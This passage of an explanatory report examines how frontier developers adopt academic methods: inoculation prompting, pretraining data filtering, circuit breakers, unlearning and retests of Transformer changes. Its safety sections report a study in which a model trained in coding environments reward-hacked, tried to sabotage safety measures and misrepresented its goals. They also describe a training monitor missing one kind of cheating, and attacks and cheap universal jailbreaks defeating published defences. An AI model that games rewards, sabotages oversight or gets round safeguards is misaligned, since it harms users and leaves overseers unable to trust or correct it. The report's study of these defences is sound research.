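The two groups discovered that they were testing the same idea, and Daniel Tan suggested the shared name. Six of the seven researchers on his paper were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, and the other was at the UK AI Security Institute. Wichers and colleagues, who wrote the second paper, included two Anthropic employees, two members of the company's fellowship programme, and people from Redwood Research and other organisations. By the rule used here, their paper is joint work with Anthropic, while Tan's is outside work.

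### Use in training Claude

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught an experimental model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that the company used for real models. The model learned to cheat and, as ARI describes, also tried to sabotage safety measures and repeatedly misrepresented its goals. When the researchers changed the system prompt to present cheating as acceptable, misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time.

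Anthropic has used inoculation prompting beyond experimental models. According to its February 2026 risk report, it used the method in "our highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that it had asked an earlier Claude model to rate every training environment for whether it might encourage power-seeking. The highest score, only 18 out of 100, went to mathematics environments with inoculation prompts.

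In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls inoculation prompting a "backup mitigation". The company first checks its training environments for flaws that would reward cheating, then monitors the model's behaviour during training. Inoculation is meant to limit the damage from cheating that both steps miss, but it can interfere with the monitoring. When Anthropic tested its monitor on known kinds of cheating, the monitor missed one kind because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible.

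The recorded lag is four months, among the shortest of these cases, though Anthropic employees helped write one of the two papers. The company doesn't say how much the method contributed to either model's behaviour. It reports mitigating but not eliminating the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview.

### Misbehaviour behind a prompt

An inoculated model is still trained on the bad examples, and later work found that ordinary prompts can bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. These models gave misaligned answers even under some harmless system prompts. Tan's group had already seen a related effect that it could not explain. The prompt "You write insecure code" could still produce broad misalignment, although it had not appeared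 in training and mentioned only insecure code.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version that applies inoculation between pretraining and post-training and marks the bad examples with a special quarantine token. On questions similar to the training data, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine.

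Africa, who had also worked on Tan's paper, and Holmes tried to solve this by replacing the English instruction with a new token (*Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). They train the token to represent the unwanted behaviour, use it as the whole inoculation prompt, then delete it from the model so that no user can type it. In one test, they fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English instruction, the model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model inoculated with the token.

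The token failed to prevent harassment or agreement with wrong answers, and it made one of the three models lose part of the useful skill in the data. Africa and Holmes also conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. Someone with access to the weights could recover much of the behaviour in one model and part of it in another. Africa and Holmes cite separate research that found ordinary inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

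Another criticism is that an inoculated model might behave well in a test simply because the prompt differs from the one used in training. Models often learn to behave differently under the exact prompts they were trained with, whatever those prompts say. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven setups and finds that researchers can misread results if they don't control for this. The change of prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, since both 2025 papers found that irrelevant instructions worked much less well than relevant ones. But the papers may overstate the effect of the instruction's meaning.

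### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on unfiltered data and on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon.

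The filter first searches documents for terms from a blocklist, which takes very little computing. Documents that contain those terms go to a small language model, which classifies the content as dangerous or as harmless text that uses the same vocabulary. Both steps together added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

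Users of an open-weight model can train it further, and this easily undoes most safety training. The main result is that the filtered models withstood attempts to teach them the filtered-out knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much training as the best existing post-training methods could withstand. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for example from a web search, so they recommend combining filtering with other defences.

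*Deep Ignorance* tested a practice that OpenAI already used. In its system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI reported that it had filtered pretraining data for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among other subjects. It reused those filters for gpt-oss, which it released days before *Deep Ignorance* appeared.

OpenAI had described its filters only briefly, so their work still gave outsiders a detailed filtering method, along with evidence that filtering can resist later tampering. That evidence comes from small models, though. A larger model might work out some of the removed knowledge from related science, and nobody outside the frontier developers can easily afford to test this at full scale.

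### Circuit breakers

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so attackers look for ways of asking that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to interrupt the harmful answer itself, however the user asked for it. The researchers were at Gray Swan AI, a security company, and at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

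The method acts on the model's activations, and uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations. If $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation vector for a text and $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector in the model being trained, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_\theta(x), h_0(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert$$

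The first loss term applies to harmful texts and is zero once the new activation vector is at a right angle to the original or points further away from it. The second applies to ordinary texts and keeps their activations where they were. For example, if the original vector for a harmful text is (3, 4), moving it to (3, 0) leaves a cosine of 0.6, so the first term continues to change it. At (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the first term has no further effect. The later layers then receive numbers that no longer represent the harmful content, and the model typically produces nonsense or stops.

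Zou and colleagues applied this to two open-weight models by training LoRA adapters. The average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test that the Zephyr team had used, fell by less than 1%.

Other researchers soon found weaknesses. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported a 100% success rate against the Llama 3 version with an attack that requires the model's weights, which is a serious problem mainly for open-weight models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. Using human testers and attacks designed for each defence, they defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic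 or Google DeepMind, so people at the companies most able to adopt circuit breakers knew about the weakness first-hand.

### Unlearning and WMDP

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. Li, Pan and colleagues, led by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published *The WMDP Benchmark* in March 2024. It contains both a test and a training method, which have fared very differently.

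The WMDP test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They cover knowledge related to dangerous work or needed for it, but the researchers removed questions that would be dangerous to publish. A high score is therefore only a rough sign that a model could help with a weapon.

The training method, called RMU, resembles circuit breakers, which came three months later. For dangerous texts, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$. For ordinary texts, it keeps them close to the original:

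$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{danger}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{ordinary}}) - h_0(x_{\text{ordinary}}) \rVert^2$$

RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the security questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Zephyr's overall score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one percentage point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, it fell sharply on the MMLU questions about virology and computer security, which might matter to a hospital or a software company.

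RMU also seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that a small amount of further training, even on unrelated text, could restore most of what RMU had suppressed. Li and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method didn't withstand fine-tuning by someone with the weights. They intended it mainly for closed models, whose developers could apply it before offering the model to customers. That answers part of the criticism, but open-weight developers still have little reason to use RMU.

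At least one frontier developer, xAI, has used the benchmark for testing. It reported WMDP scores in its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, 17 months after the benchmark appeared. The card also describes filters on users' requests about biological and chemical weapons, but there is no sign that xAI used RMU.

### What developers run in production

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, announced a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI says it built the standard entirely from defences that developers already run in production, so the standard is partial evidence of what they use. The announcement mentions refusal training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read its reasoning, but not circuit breakers, unlearning or pretraining filters.

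That omission is only weak evidence. The list is evidently incomplete, since it leaves out the pretraining filters that OpenAI has documented. The standard also specifies which attacks a model should withstand but not how to build the model, so a model that withstood them using circuit breakers would pass.

FAR.AI's test results better show how much the choice and quality of defences matter. Its researchers combined known attack techniques automatically and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop one that worked in every field tested. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this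 way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence. It says every weakness it found has a remedy already in use elsewhere. If so, the weaker developers could improve a great deal without adopting the less tested training methods.

### Reasons for the difference

Ease of testing can't be the main reason for inoculation prompting's success. The method is very easy to try, because a developer only adds a sentence to some of its training prompts and leaves the data, the training objective and the model's internals alone. But circuit breakers and RMU are also easy to try, since both need only a short training run on a finished model. OpenAI also uses pretraining filters, which are much harder to evaluate because a proper comparison requires two pretraining runs.

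Robustness is a better explanation, although inoculation prompting is not very robust either. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from learning the wrong lesson from flawed training. Usually nobody is trying to defeat it, so the developer benefits even if it works only partly. Circuit breakers and unlearning are meant to stop people who want dangerous help and will keep trying until something works. A defence that worked against last year's attacks may do little to stop them.

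Separate classifiers, including the probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built, are also a convenient alternative for hosted models. A classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so it can't make the model worse at virology. The developer can update it as soon as a new attack appears and relax it for a trusted laboratory, which would need a different version of the model if the developer had used unlearning. Circuit breakers could still add protection behind a classifier, but a developer would have to show that the gain was worth another change to its main product.

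This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier, so defences inside the model are much more valuable. Pretraining filters have the best published evidence of surviving further training, which may be why OpenAI applied them to gpt-oss while RMU and circuit breakers remained in research.

Having staff who had worked on inoculation prompting probably helped Anthropic adopt it, because they could argue for the method and knew how to apply it. But a connection to a method's researchers is not enough on its own. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind circuit breakers, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, but OpenAI has not documented using the method. Dan Hendrycks, who worked on both circuit breakers and WMDP, advises xAI on safety, and xAI used the WMDP benchmark but apparently neither project's training method.

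Loss of ordinary performance is the hardest explanation to assess. The published losses are small, but they were measured on models with seven or eight billion parameters, using broad tests that may miss damage in a particular field. Developers can easily measure a one-point loss on MMLU, but they have no equally good measure of the protection they would get in return. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

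## Why many published methods fail to carry over

The Sophia optimizer lost its advantage once other researchers tuned AdamW properly, and circuit breakers failed against attacks designed to beat them. Each case suggests why one method went unused, but neither shows how often published gains disappear. Measuring how often that happens requires testing many methods in the same way.

### Two large retests

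*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) retested proposed changes to the Transformer. The team, then at Google, reimplemented the changes in one codebase and compared 51 variants with a 223-million-parameter baseline. They pretrained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it separately for language understanding, news summaries and factual questions. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

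By the team's figures, only 15 of the 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and only eight lowered it by more than 0.02. Five of those eight were SwiGLU and its close relatives, which multiply two transformed versions of a layer's input. The other three, including two forms of mixture-of-experts, gave the model about two to five times as many parameters.

Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or were first developed in the same codebase. A method that works best in its inventors' code may depend on details that no paper mentions.

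Narang and colleagues also checked their own test for faults. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all found it correct. Almost every variant used the same training settings, which could have put some at a disadvantage, so the team tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same stage.

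*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* concluded that changes to the Transformer often don't carry over to new code and new tasks. The better evidence for this is the paper's retest of published changes. The paper also cites their low adoption, but using that to explain low adoption would be circular.

Raffel (2026), a member of the team, writes in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* that the exceptions, mixture-of-experts and SwiGLU, have lasted. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use both. Root mean square normalisation is arguably another exception, since it improved the 2021 results, made training about 5% faster, and is also in gpt-oss. It came from two universities, whereas SwiGLU and the Transformer versions of mixture-of-experts came from Google.

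Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 other changes, most of them newer, and with larger models. They trained each model on about 23 billion tokens and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. These are six of the 19:

| Change | What it does | Effect at 1.2 billion parameters | Effect at 3 billion |
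|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | gives zero attention to tokens with below-average weights | +0.9 points | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | moves one of each layer's normalisation steps | +0.7 | training failed |
| QK-norm | normalises queries and keys | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-norm with GeGLU | also swaps SwiGLU for a relative | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Attention residuals | let a layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers | −6.1 | −6.7 |
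| Sigmoid attention | replaces the softmax | −16.1 | −18.0 |

At the smaller model size, six changes beat the baseline by more than twice the standard deviation of repeated baseline runs. Testing 19 changes will probably produce some successes by luck, and only Softpick and HybridNorm remained after a correction for this. HybridNorm then failed in all three attempts at three billion parameters, each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 planned steps.

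The correction also rejected QK-norm, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3. Repeated runs at the smaller size and a single run at the larger one suggest that QK-norm helps, so a strict correction can discard useful methods too.

The choice of measurement also matters. Sigmoid attention's loss on held-out text was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its benchmark score fell by 16 points. A paper that reported only the loss would have made the method look nearly harmless.

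Attention residuals are harder to judge. Moonshot, which proposed them, reported a benefit in a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues didn't train models of that size, and they used the same settings for every change, so their result may not apply to Moonshot's models.

### Gains that change with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how a method's benefit depends on the size of the training run. They measured it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. Suppose the old method's loss, without the part that no model can remove, is $aC^{-\alpha}$ at compute $C$, and the new method's is $bC^{-\beta}$. The new method then matches the old one with compute $C/G$, where

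$$G(C) = \Big(\frac{a}{b}\Big)^{1/\beta}\, C^{(\beta-\alpha)/\beta}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is even slightly larger than $\alpha$, the gain keeps growing with compute. If $\beta$ is smaller, the gain shrinks until the new method is worse than the old one.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network common in language modelling before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the small end of their experiments and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. They also built a Transformer without several improvements made since 2017, and its scaling exponent was almost the same as the modern one's. Those improvements therefore seem to help by about the same factor at every scale.

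Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times over an LSTM, which is the product of three factors:

- about 352 from the switch to the Transformer
- about 3.7 from the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text
- about 2.6 from everything else they included

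The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most published changes to the Transformer would have to fall within the remaining 12%, so even a real improvement would usually be small.

A small experiment can also rank methods wrongly. Suppose a university group tests two methods with $10^{18}$ operations, and a developer wants to use one of them in a run of $10^{24}$:

| | Gain at $10^{18}$ | Change with each tenfold increase | Gain at $10^{24}$ |
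|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2.0 | × 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Method B | 0.8 | × 1.3 | 3.9 |

The university group would recommend A and abandon B, but in the large run, A would nearly double the compute needed and B would cut it by about three quarters.

Experiments at several sizes can reveal such a trend, but extrapolating it is uncertain, as with the Stanford prediction that Muon would lose its advantage in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the growth from 7.9 to 29, but their 88% figure also depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might reduce the difference.

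Another experiment also found that the smaller changes add up to little. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24 per year, while six years of better data were worth a factor of 12. They used fairly easy benchmarks and did limited tuning. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models.

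They also argue that much of the work on recipes shouldn't be valued by how much compute it saves, because its main benefit may have been to prevent large runs from breaking down or becoming too slow. Small runs seldom have these problems, so a university group could easily underrate a method that solves them, or never think to look for one.

### Weak baselines and lucky results

Scale can't explain every failure, since Narang and colleagues saw methods fail on a model of ordinary research size for its time. A simpler explanation is that many of the original gains came from comparisons with badly tuned baselines. For several optimizers claimed to double training speed, much of the speed-up came from such comparisons.

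The true share of useful changes is probably somewhat higher than the retests indicate, because both retests used settings that suited the baseline, and a new method might need different ones. The 25 attempts to rescue the Universal Transformer suggest that tuning isn't always enough, but they involved only one method.

Even correctly measured gains may shrink when methods are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the improvements they tested, they got a 21.7-fold gain, but using all of them together gave only 7.9-fold. Two methods may partly fix the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place. A developer whose recipe already includes many improvements should expect a smaller gain from a new one than its paper reports.

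Published gains can also be due to chance. Three runs of the Tencent team's baseline that differed only in their random numbers scored from 48.15% to 48.53%. A paper that compares one run of each method could present a difference of that size as progress. If 19 changes were all useless, there would still be about a 62% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. The same can happen across a field if many groups each try something and only those with good results publish.

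### The cost of a failed run

A developer may also believe that a method works and still not risk a large training run on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that companies with the largest runs may prefer proven methods because they lose more when a run fails, while companies with less computing power have to look for riskier ways to save.

A larger training run increases the possible saving from a new method along with the possible loss, so size alone doesn't explain why developers are more reluctant to try new methods on large runs. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of saving a tenth of the cost and a 10% chance of ruining the run. For a run that costs $1 million, the expected saving is $90,000 and the expected loss is $100,000. For a run that costs $100 million, both are a hundred times larger, so the method is still not quite worth trying. There must be another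 reason for the extra caution, such as the company being able to afford only one run of that size or falling months behind its competitors if the run failed.

Developers can also reduce the risk by first testing a method on smaller models, as Moonshot did with Muon. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so the largest companies are well placed to do this. Such tests use relatively little compute and can catch problems like HybridNorm's failure at three billion parameters.

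All the known adopters of Muon are Chinese companies. This fits Epoch AI's argument, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. But the largest American developers don't disclose their optimizers, so the public record would look the same if they all used Muon. The argument also doesn't apply to circuit breakers or unlearning, because neither puts a pretraining run at risk.

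### Secrecy

Outside researchers have to compare their methods with public recipes. If a group improves on last year's best public recipe by 10%, a closed developer may already have an equivalent improvement and gain nothing from the group's method, and the group has no way to find out.

This may be getting worse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that AI research groups published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

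Secrecy also hides the developers' problems. Outsiders learned of the weakness in MiniMax's linear-attention model only when the company explained its return to full attention. Outside safety researchers lack information including how people use a model, how its safeguards fail and what the developer's internal tests measure. A university group can't test a safeguard on real traffic the way Anthropic tested its classifiers.

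But secrecy can't explain the results of the two retests, because both used public baselines and most of the changes still failed. Secrecy more plausibly explains why a method that works in public tests might be of no use to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Rewards for novelty

Universities are often said to reward new ideas more than reliable ones. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides some relevant evidence. It scores the novelty of AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020 by how unusual each paper's combination of references is. In 2020, the median score of purely academic teams was 2.8 times that of purely industrial ones.

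Industrial teams had more influence by other measures. Their papers from 2015 were about 74% more likely than academic papers to be among the most cited. Of the leading 2022 models in a separate list of notable models, industrial teams produced 25 and academic teams produced two.

These figures show a difference in what the two groups publish, but they don't show that academic incentives caused it or that the more novel methods worked less well. Researchers without large computers may choose unusual problems because they can't compete on the usual ones. An unusual reference list is also a poor guide to whether a method is hard to use.

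Narang and colleagues found that small changes were among the most likely to help, which does fit the incentive explanation. SwiGLU, for example, changes one step inside a layer, which may look too modest to advance a researcher's career. If reviewers prefer more elaborate changes, researchers will produce more of the kind that carry over badly.

Liang and colleagues also found that industrial teams cited each other more than expected. Some academic methods may therefore go unused because company researchers never notice them, although Epoch AI says the big companies still follow the academic literature.

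### Different topics

Outsiders may also work on problems that developers aren't trying to solve. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI publications from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, they counted 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers. About 12% of the university papers and about 16% of the company papers concerned safety and reliability.

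The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risks in everyday use:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
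| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six for every company paper on medical settings, so the two groups seem to have different priorities. Both still neglect these subjects, since all the risk areas together account for only 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers.

Strauss and colleagues' paper counts don't measure adoption, and they may be a poor guide to what companies work on. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, yet OpenAI filters its pretraining data and Anthropic screens Claude's conversations. A company can rely heavily on a practice but describe it only in a system card, and the collection excluded system cards.

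The study covers no nonprofits either. This is a serious gap for understanding adoption, because METR, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk all developed tests or methods described in earlier sections. Language models sorted the papers into categories, and the keyword searches would miss papers that used different terms.

Companies may make little use of some academic work, such as research on bias in medical advice, because they focus on different topics. But Anthropic and OpenAI put considerable effort into preventing misuse, so a difference in topics can't explain why companies passed over circuit breakers or unlearning.

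### Whether adoption is the right measure

Raffel objects to judging academic research by its usefulness to companies. He points out that most researchers and practitioners work with small models, so a method that reliably helps them is valuable even if it doesn't improve frontier models. On this view, DPO and LoRA would have been successes even if no frontier developer had used them.

He also chooses to do work that large companies don't want. One of his research programmes aimed to let scattered communities build powerful models together, without a central company. More recently he has worked on the risks of AI, and he says this work is often opposed to industry's interests. He doesn't object to academics who want to improve frontier models, but he rejects the assumption that everyone should.

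This argument is convincing as a defence of academic research in general. A low rate of adoption doesn't show that universities are failing, because many of their researchers had other goals.

Some safety research can achieve its goal only if a frontier developer adopts it, whatever the researchers think of the company. A training method meant to stop a frontier model from deceiving its users protects nobody until the company that trains the model applies it. Similarly, only the company can install a monitor for dangerous requests to a hosted model. Adoption isn't sufficient, though, because a developer may adopt a method that doesn't work.

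Other safety research can succeed without any developer's cooperation, so counting adoptions would undervalue it. The researchers who broke circuit breakers gave others a better idea of how far to trust the method. An outside test can inform customers or regulators even if the developer dislikes the result, and a developer's refusal to use a good safeguard may be a reason for regulation.

### The missing denominator

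People remember the methods that companies adopted and forget most of the others, so they can easily see false patterns in the successes. Suppose frontier developers adopted ten of the 1,000 methods published in some period, and eight of the ten were easy to try. If 800 of the 1,000 were easy to try, developers adopted 1% of the easy methods and 1% of the difficult ones. Ease made no difference to adoption, even though most of the adopted methods were easy to try.

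Avoiding this mistake would require knowing how many methods developers tried and dropped, and why. Companies have little reason to publish this, since a list of failures would save their competitors time. Meta's remark that DPO worked better than PPO and MiniMax's account of its return to full attention are useful exceptions, though neither company published scores for the method it rejected.

The two retests partly solve the problem because they started from published methods, whether or not anyone had adopted them. But the Tencent team included only changes that had public code or a detailed description and had already been tested on a model with at least 500 million parameters. That left out less developed ideas, so the failure rate among all published changes could be higher. The retests also covered only changes to the Transformer's architecture. Nobody has published a comparable test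 of safety training methods on a frontier model, and an outside group couldn't run one without a developer's help.
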